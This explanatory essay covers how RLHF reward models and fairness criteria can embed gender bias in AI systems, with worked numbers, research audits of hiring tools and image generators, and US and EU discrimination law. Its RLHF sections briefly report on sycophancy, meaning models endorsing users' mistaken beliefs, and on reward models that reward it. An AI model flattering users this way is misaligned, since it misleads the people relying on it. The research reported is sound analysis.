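Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so companies that build language models usually learn an objective from comparisons. Annotators, who may be people or other AI systems, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices, and the score it gives an answer becomes the objective for the language model's further training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If annotators are slightly biased towards one gender, the score can be too, even though nobody wrote gender into the objective.

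### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers, r₁ and r₂, to the chance that an annotator chooses the first:

P(answer 1 chosen) = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a prompt asks which of two equally qualified candidates, a woman and a man, an employer should interview for an engineering job. Two answers are equally well written, but one recommends the man and the other the woman. If annotators choose the answer that recommends the man 55 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Scores with this gap correctly reflect the annotators' preferences. The fault lies in using those preferences as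 the training target, because they are only a proxy for quality.

### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

Engineers next train the language model to maximise:

average reward − c · (drift from the starting model)

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and c is the weight of the penalty. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to:

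starting probability × e^(reward/c)

A reward gap of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds of recommending the man by e^(0.2/c). If c is 0.1, that factor is e², or about 7.4, so a model that used to recommend the man and the woman equally often now recommends the man 88 percent of the time.

| Penalty weight c | Odds of recommending the man multiplied by | Share of answers recommending the man |
|---|---|---|
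| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the language model reproduces the annotators' 55 to 45 split. At any lower weight, the model exaggerates the split, much as the accuracy objective exaggerated the share of women among cooks in photographs.

The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. If the model initially recommended the man 1 percent of the time, the same reward gap would raise that to about 7 percent, an increase of 6 points instead of 38. Shapira and colleagues prove that the shift is small whenever the starting model is nearly certain of its answer. Gender bias of this kind should therefore be worst in close decisions, such as a choice between two equally qualified applicants.

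A reward model can also distort answers without any further training. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If four answers differ only in whether they recommend a man or a woman, and the reward model gives higher scores to those that recommend the man, the system recommends the woman only when all four answers do. If each answer is equally likely to recommend either candidate, that happens one time in 16.

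These calculations are idealised, because training rarely reaches the exact solution and real answers also differ in length, accuracy and tone, which may affect the score far more than gender does. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, but its theorem applies to any behaviour measurable in an answer. In its experiments, reward gaps were common, and optimising against them changed behaviour in every configuration tested.

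### Gender bias in text reward models

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured such gaps directly. They examined 27 reward models and similar systems, five of them in depth. All five are openly available and score well on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models.

One test, WinoGender, uses sentences about people in various occupations. The researchers made 240 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used female pronouns and the other male ones, and recorded which version got the higher score. (They report log-odds, which the table converts to percentages.)

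| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pairs in which the female version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 47% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 27% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 65% |

Skywork-8B clearly favours the male versions, InternLM2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B favour the female ones, and the other two are within statistical error of an even split. The five reward models therefore show no consistent bias towards men or women.

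A second test, StereoSet, gives a short context and compares a stereotypical continuation with one that contradicts the stereotype. Each of the five models scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 52 to 67 percent of the 242 gender pairs. ArmoRM-8B, which had looked the least biased on WinoGender, had the highest rate. The results may differ partly because the tests measure different things. A model that favoured "he" for plumbers and "she" for nurses by equal amounts would follow stereotypes but have no overall preference for either pronoun.

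The wider group shows the same pattern. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured their opposites. On WinoGender, six leaned male, four leaned female and six leaned neither way.

Across 24 reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender, so choosing a model with a higher score doesn't solve the problem of gender bias. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most overall, but in 56 percent of pairs it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one. A language model trained on its scores might learn to give irrelevant answers.

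The results also depend on how the researchers posed the task. When they added an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork-8B favoured the male version in 61 percent of pairs, down from 73 percent, and InternLM2-7B stopped favouring irrelevant sentences. They did not train language models on these scores, so the effect on finished products is unknown.

Annotators may not be the main source of these differences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that the five models learned from partly overlapping preference data but lean in different directions, which suggests that much of the bias is specific to each training run. Another possible source is the language model underlying each reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word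 answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

More generally, the Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. They did not test gender, but stereotypes often associate achievement with men and relationships with women, so the choice of base model could plausibly affect gender bias.

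### Gender bias in image reward models

Image generators use reward models too, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when software optimises the reward score. An image generator starts from random noise. The researchers left the generators unchanged but repeatedly adjusted this noise to raise the score, then compared the images before and after.

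The worst results came from PickScore, a reward model trained on anonymous web users' picks of their favourite among several generated images. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier labelled as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. The average increase was 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore is meant to measure how much people like an image, and its formula has no explicit term for nudity.

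Optimisation also changed the apparent gender and race of people in the images. The researchers started with images of women and used prompts that did not mention gender. After optimisation for ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences, a classifier labelled more than 39 percent of the women as men. For CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, the figure was 26 percent. After optimisation for ImageReward or HPS, a third preference-based model, more than 80 percent of the images of Black people were classified as showing white people.

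When the researchers scored pictures of people at work, the rewards correlated with women's share of employment in each occupation. So a picture of a woman in a mostly male occupation would tend to get a lower reward for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Software judged both gender and sexual content in these tests, and its mistakes may differ between women and men. The experiment adjusted the noise rather than training a generator on the score, and training could have larger or smaller effects. The experiment also does not identify the source of the bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues list several possible sources, including the generated images in the training data, the annotators' preferences and the design of the reward models.

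### Audits of language models in hiring

Most employers who use a language model can't inspect its reward model, so outside researchers test its decisions instead. Researchers at Bocconi University in Italy published one of the largest such audits in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026. They had registered their plans in May 2024 under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

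Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a study of AI used to write and screen résumés. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, assigning a gender at random in each prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the wording 81 percent of the time.

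In the screening step, women and men received nearly the same scores on average, but women scored lower in some male-dominated jobs and higher in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes figures from Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School who commented on the study. The gap in scores was about 2.7 percent in the most segregated occupations. Where women hold fewer than 10 percent of the jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Recommended pay differed by an average of 1.6 percent, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

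These gaps are small for any one applicant. But if 10,000 women applied for jobs in the most male-dominated occupations, about 480 fewer would pass the first screening than if they passed at the same rate as men. Carrasco Farré concludes that auditors should check each occupation separately, since a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular job.

Earlier tests often found that models favoured women. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one with a female first name and one with a male, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the résumés could not explain the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which reviews this research, reports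 that nearly all the models consistently favoured the candidates with female names across 70 professions.

Carrasco Farré suggests that studies have disagreed because opposite biases in different occupations cancel out. This can't fully explain Rozado's result, because cancellation would produce an average near zero unless women dominated most of the 70 professions. The form of the question may matter more. When a model must choose between two equal candidates, even a very slight bias can decide the outcome, but the same bias would barely change the scores if the model rated each candidate separately.

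The model and the task also affect the result. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models by comparing how often they said yes to men and to women. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points, and two had no measurable gap. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest well-known model in the group, favoured men, by 1.92 points. But in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), models advising job candidates on pay recommended that men ask for more than women with identical qualifications. The average difference was $2,408 in the first of its two studies.

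### Why audits can't identify the cause

These audits examine only a model's final decisions, so they can't show whether the bias comes from pretraining, the reward or the prompt. Suppose a finished model recommends the woman in 60 percent of close decisions. It may have done so before RLHF, with a neutral reward leaving the rate unchanged. Or the starting model may have recommended men and women equally often, and a reward gap of only 0.04, with a penalty weight of 0.1, moved the rate to 60 percent. An instruction in the employer's prompt could have the same effect.

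*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that models which favoured women more also tended to favour minority candidates more. The training that developers use to align their models could explain this correlation, but so could shared pretraining text.

A developer with access to the model before and after RLHF could do better. If training came close to the exact solution, the reward gap follows from the change in the odds:

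reward gap = c · ln(odds after/odds before)

For example, if the odds of recommending the man rose from 1.5 to 4 and the penalty weight was 0.1, the implied gap would be about 0.1 in the man's favour. Christian and colleagues use the same relationship to treat the difference between any two language models as an implicit reward.

### Adding a known dose of bias

An experiment can identify the cause by changing only the preferences. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend one of two job openings to a person. One opening was in an occupation where women held at least 90 percent of the jobs, and the other was in an occupation where they held at most 10 percent. The descriptions of the person differed only in whether the name and pronouns were female or male.

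The researchers had each language model choose between the two recommendations according to the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which sets out how they should behave. They then added bias by reversing, with probability q, each choice that went against the gender stereotype. At q = 0 the choices stayed as they were, and at q = 1 every choice matched the stereotype. If 55 percent matched to begin with, a q of 0.4 would raise the share to 73 percent.

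They trained two kinds of reward model on these choices. Five were ordinary neural networks, whose scores come without reasons. The other kind was a weighted sum of scores on a rubric:

reward = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w₈₉·s₈₉

Each s measures one behaviour drawn from the constitution, such as overstating certainty, and the weights come from the preference data. The researchers then used each reward model to select the better recommendation for 1,000 new people, each described once as a woman and once as a man, and trained language models on the selected recommendations.

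With the neural reward models, adding more bias to the preferences led to substantially more stereotyped job recommendations. It also led to more stereotyped film recommendations, although the added bias concerned only jobs. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little, however much bias was added. The pattern was similar for all three language models tested.

The rubric limits the bias because it has no item for whether an answer matches a stereotype. One item covers treating people differently because of a characteristic such as gender. A grader checks it by comparing the answer with a new answer to the same prompt with the demographic details removed. This item doesn't record which group benefits, so no weight on it can directly reward sending women to nursing and men to construction. The rubric could still reward a stereotype indirectly, through another item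 that correlates with it.

However, the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The researchers fitted it to 200 of the altered choices together with unaltered data from other tasks, but trained the neural models on 400 altered choices. Some of the rubric's stability could come from the unaltered data diluting the altered choices. The language models also learned from a fixed set of answers, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimisation might exploit the rubric.

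### Other remedies

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt, but it worked badly in the PNAS study. According to Carrasco Farré, telling the models to be neutral did almost nothing, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, many times the original gap.

Written principles can guide the preferences themselves, with mixed results. In the job experiment, before the researchers added any bias, 52 to 58 percent of the choices made under the constitution matched gender stereotypes, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if names were ignored. The constitution also discourages sycophancy, but the preferences of one of the three models, Gemma, still produced a reward for it. This reward appeared in the rubric as a positive weight on the sycophancy item, so Gaebler and colleagues could replace it with a penalty. The change made the trained models'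 ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user had praised it.

Engineers can also edit a reward model after training. The model's last step is usually a weighted sum of internal features. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look for the direction in which those features move as an unwanted attribute, such as length, increases. They then reduce the part of the weights that lies along that direction, so that answers no longer score higher just for being longer. On three tests of bias, this raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, which were larger gains than those from two methods that required retraining. Language models trained on an edited reward were also less wordy and less sycophantic.

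Liu and colleagues worked on attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, not gender. Engineers could look for a gender direction in the same way, but removing one direction might leave others that encode gender. The biographies in *Bias in Bios* still revealed gender after researchers deleted the obvious clues.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty just large enough to keep training from making an unwanted behaviour more common. In the engineering example, subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every answer that recommends the man would cancel the annotators' preference and keep the split at 50 to 50. The method only prevents an increase, so a model that recommended the man 70 percent of the time before the corrected training would still do so afterwards.

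## Which fairness criterion should an objective state, and who should choose it?

An employer who wants the objective to include fairness has to choose which criterion to use. If the records show that a larger share of men than of women performed well, no imperfect system can satisfy every criterion at once.

### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the employer's records imply that 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women are qualified. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The system accepts 60 percent of the qualified people in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. Its precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified, is 80 percent for both groups.

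The system accepts 300 of the 500 qualified men and 180 of the 300 qualified women. If 80 percent of the people it accepts in each group are qualified, it must also accept 75 of the 500 unqualified men, a false positive rate of 15 percent, and 45 of the 700 unqualified women, a rate of 6.4 percent. The false positive rates can't be equal unless something else changes.

The same steps work for any numbers. Out of n people with base rate p, a system accepts TPR · p · n who are qualified, where TPR is the true positive rate. If its precision is PPV, it also accepts (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each of those. Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) · n, gives the false positive rate:

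FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Chouldechova (2017) uses this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that two groups with different base rates can't have all of the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate. The employer could raise the women's false positive rate to 15 percent by accepting 105 unqualified women instead of 45, but the precision for women would drop to 63 percent. Or it could lower the men's false positive rate to 6.4 percent at the same precision, but it would accept only 26 percent of the qualified men.

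Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration by group, the same average score (x) for qualified women and men, and the same average score (y) for unqualified women and men. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p = p · x + (1 − p) · y

If qualified people have an average score of 0.7, unqualified men must average 0.30 and unqualified women 0.13. The same pair of averages can fit two different base rates only if qualified people average 1 and unqualified people average 0, which means perfect prediction. So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result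 applies to human judges and recruiters as much as to software.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that the software labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The software's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

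The proofs take the recorded outcome as given. If managers underrated women, some or all of the difference in base rates comes from errors in the record, and correcting them would reduce the conflict.

### Four answers to one hiring problem

Suppose an employer has 400 jobs for 600 men and 600 women. A model gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores match the employer's records, so 80 percent of the high scorers and 20 percent of the low scorers would earn good ratings. The high scorers are 300 men and 100 women, so the base rates are again 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women.

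| Rule | Men hired | Women hired | Good performers, according to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 300 | 100 | 320 |
| Equal true positive rates | 206 | 194 | 264 |
| Equal selection rates | 200 | 200 | 260 |

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend estimating each person's chance of the outcome as accurately as possible and then applying the same threshold to everyone. If a given mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects, this rule leads to the best decision about each person that the information allows.

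In the example, it accepts 80 percent of the qualified men but 44 percent of the qualified women. Corbett-Davies and Goel would not call that discrimination, because everyone with a high score gets a job and nobody with a low score does. A double standard would show up in how the employer treats people near the threshold. Error rates also depend on the scores of people far from it, so they differ whenever the groups' scores are spread differently.

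The most accurate estimate of the risk of reoffending may need to include gender. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who applied the same threshold to everyone's gender-neutral score would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates give decision makers a reason to collect better information. Their predictions of violent reoffending ranked Black and white defendants by risk about equally well, but had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when those predictions were barely better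 than random. This shows that a decision maker can satisfy the criterion by using worse information, but it doesn't show that most would do so.

If the record is biased, they advise finding a better outcome to predict. For example, policing probably distorts arrests for violence less than arrests for minor drug offences. An employer could similarly replace managers' ratings with a blindly graded work sample. This advice doesn't help an employer who has only the ratings.

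**Equal error rates.** The one-threshold rule rejects 100 of the 180 qualified women and 60 of the 300 qualified men. A qualified woman can reasonably object that she is less likely to be hired than an equally qualified man, and that she did nothing to cause the difference. The employer can reply that it can't pick out those 100 women, because 400 unqualified women have the same scores.

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) conclude that equal error rates are a sensible test when the record is sound but the model is less accurate for one group. They reject the test when the record is biased, because the error rates are calculated from that record.

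The **equal selection rates** criterion doesn't use the record, which is its main advantage here. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. According to Weerts and colleagues, it is fair when selection benefits everyone selected and the groups either are equally able or would have been without unjust obstacles. An interview invitation nearly meets the first condition. The second is an assumption that the employer can't check against its own ratings.

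Even if women and men are equally able, the result of equal selection rates depends on how the record went wrong. Suppose 300 women really have an 80 percent chance of performing well, but managers overlooked 200 of them at random, so the model gives those 200 low scores. Equal selection rates then require the employer to hire 100 of the 500 women with low scores, and only about 40 of those hired will be women the managers overlooked. The employer gets about 284 good performers, compared with 320 with one threshold for everyone.

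Now suppose managers took the same number of points off every woman's rating. The ratings still rank the women correctly, so the employer can use a lower threshold for women to select 200 who are as good as the 200 men, and gets 320 good performers after all. Weerts and colleagues defend separate thresholds in this situation, because one threshold applied to biased ratings holds women to a higher standard of ability.

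**Effects on welfare.** Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most fairness criteria serve the employer, because they accept any inequality that matches a difference in how much workers contribute to profit. In one of his examples, a company doesn't promote a woman because its software predicts that she is more likely to have children and so less likely to work outside regular hours. An economist then testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit.

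Kasy would instead ask how each decision changes people's lives, and would give more weight to gains for those who are worse off. In the example, hiring a low-scoring woman instead of a high-scoring man loses the employer 0.6 of a good performer on average, according to the records. If society values both profit and applicants' welfare, the swap is worthwhile when the job would benefit the woman enough more than the man to outweigh that loss. If women start out worse off, equalizing welfare can require hiring them at a higher rate than men, which even a rule of equal selection rates would forbid.

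This approach relies less on managers' ratings, since the benefit of a job to an applicant doesn't depend on what a manager thought of past staff. But it needs data on how people fare with and without the job. A system that always rejects a certain kind of applicant produces no data on how they fare with it, so the employer would have to hire some of them at random or find the evidence elsewhere. Somebody also has to set the weights.

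Kasy also argues that the criteria stop conflicting as profits approach the maximum an employer could earn by knowing exactly how productive each applicant would be. An employer who makes the best use of imperfect scores can still have very unequal error rates, as the one-threshold rule does here.

### Three objections to putting a metric in the objective

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this. A gap in selection rates can be a useful warning, but software that minimises the gap may close it without fixing what caused it.

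One example is a disease that is harder to detect in one group because its members more often lack symptoms. Equal treatment rates would require doctors to give more people in that group a treatment with severe side effects, with no evidence of which ones are ill.

An objective that leaves out fairness has the same problem, because accuracy on biased ratings is also a metric that has become a target. A more practical response is to keep some measures out of the objective and use them only as checks. An employer that trains a model for equal selection rates could check how the women it hires perform on the work sample. If they do no better than women picked at random, the system is meeting its target without selecting the more able women.

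**Gaps can close by levelling down.** Suppose the number of jobs in the example is no longer limited, and the employer wants to make the fewest mistakes while keeping true positive rates equal. Raising the women's rate from 44 to 80 percent would mean hiring 320 women with low scores, which adds 192 mistakes. Lowering the men's rate from 80 to 44 percent would mean rejecting 133 men with high scores, which adds only 80. Rejecting the men therefore meets the objective with fewer mistakes, but no additional women are hired.

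Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that this results naturally from maximising accuracy under an equality constraint. They ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. Fairlearn, applied to census income data, equalised selection rates and true positive rates by raising women's and lowering men's. IBM's toolkit did much the same with German credit data. The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't show whether the men's losses were necessary to help the women. Most fairness reports would not reveal the losses, because they give only the gap between groups and not each group's rate.

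Some philosophers accept levelling down because they value equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that most egalitarians also care how well off people are, and that nobody gains when a cancer test misses more cases in one group just to match another. This objection to levelling down is weaker when places are limited. Weerts and colleagues point out that with exactly 400 jobs, rejecting a man opens a place for someone else. The objection is stronger for medical tests and loans, and for job ads that a platform could balance by showing them to fewer men.

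Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group:

minimise error subject to TPR_w ≥ r and TPR_m ≥ r

With r at 60 percent and no limit on jobs, the employer hires 140 more women with low scores and rejects no additional men. This adds 84 mistakes, barely more than levelling down does, but 28 more qualified women get jobs. A gap of 20 points remains, and the employer has to justify choosing 60 percent.

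**Two gender categories leave people out.** The formulas work with any number of groups, so the main difficulty is too little data. If a test includes only 20 qualified non-binary applicants and the system accepts 12 of them, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. A constraint based on so few people would mostly adjust the system to chance variation. The employer can still let applicants describe their own gender, review decisions about small groups individually, and test whether changing only the gender stated in a file changes the result.

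Broad categories can also hide differences within a group. If a system accepts 80 percent of women without children and 20 percent of mothers, and the two groups are the same size, its overall acceptance rate for women is 50 percent, which may match the rate for men. Champion notes that researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". Adding mothers as a separate group would expose the problem, but each new group adds another goal that may conflict with the others.

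### Who should choose

In practice, whoever trains the model often chooses the criterion. Weerts and colleagues question whether machine learning practitioners have the moral authority to decide how benefits and burdens are shared, and recommend that they at least publish the reasons for their choices.

One alternative is to ask the people affected. A researcher could describe two systems, one with 320 good performers and a gap of 36 points in true positive rates, the other with 264 and no gap, and ask which is better. The researcher could then vary the numbers until people are indifferent, which shows how much of one goal they would trade for the other. Someone indifferent between these two systems would give up about 1.6 good performers to close the gap by one point, and engineers could turn that figure into a penalty weight.

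People may answer differently if they see selection rates or scores instead of true positive rates. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) studies how people judge fairness when groups differ in their distribution of risk. This difference is why supporters of a single threshold disagree with supporters of equal error rates. Someone must also decide whose answers to include in the average. Managers and rejected applicants may want opposite things, and an average could satisfy neither group.

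In participatory design, the people affected help to decide what the system predicts, which information it uses and whether the employer should build it at all, whereas a survey takes these decisions as given. Women returning from parental leave, for example, might suggest that the system should record why an applicant has a career gap. This suggestion would be more useful than their views on the right penalty weight, because it could make the predictions both fairer and more accurate. But participants have little influence if the employer is free to ignore them.

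Engineers can also show decision makers the whole range of good trade-offs. Champion explains that a trade-off is Pareto optimal if no other option does better on one goal without doing worse on another. One approach sets priorities first and looks for the single best model that fits them. Another finds many Pareto optimal models and lets the decision maker pick. Champion cites a comparison on census income data in which a method guided by priorities and one without them both found good sets of trade-offs. Neither method was consistently better, so the choice between them has to rest partly on values.

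However, a company that sees the full range of models first can adopt whichever principle is cheapest. It would have less freedom to do so if it committed to a minimum standard before seeing the models, then chose among those that meet it.

### What the law allows

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people differently because of sex. It also covers disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down a high school diploma requirement that excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. Kasy notes that a ratio of selection rates below 80 percent often counts as a sign of discrimination. The one-threshold rule hires 50 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women, a ratio of 33 percent.

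An employer may therefore need to look for a gap but have little freedom to close it by setting a separate threshold for women, since federal law bars adjusting employment test results by sex. Using gender only to improve accuracy is also risky. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. Courts have been more permissive in criminal cases. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a risk assessment's use of gender because it improved accuracy, but the court did not rule on whether this violated equal protection. It is safer for an employer to change the features or choose a less discriminatory model that treats every applicant alike.

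The federal government has turned against disparate impact claims. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need only show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less harmful alternative would work equally well.

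Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old guidelines. Neither step repeals the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, maintains that the statute's disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI tools. Workers can sue without the agency's support, but courts may adopt the Justice Department's view.

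EU law similarly forbids direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination. It allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because employers had to assess each candidate individually and could still choose the man. Software that automatically lowered the threshold for every woman would be hard to reconcile with these rulings, while a tie-breaker that a person reviews would be easier to defend.

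The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announces that members approved the changes in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval later that month. Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the duties are unchanged but now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

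Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Discrimination law already applies to hiring software.
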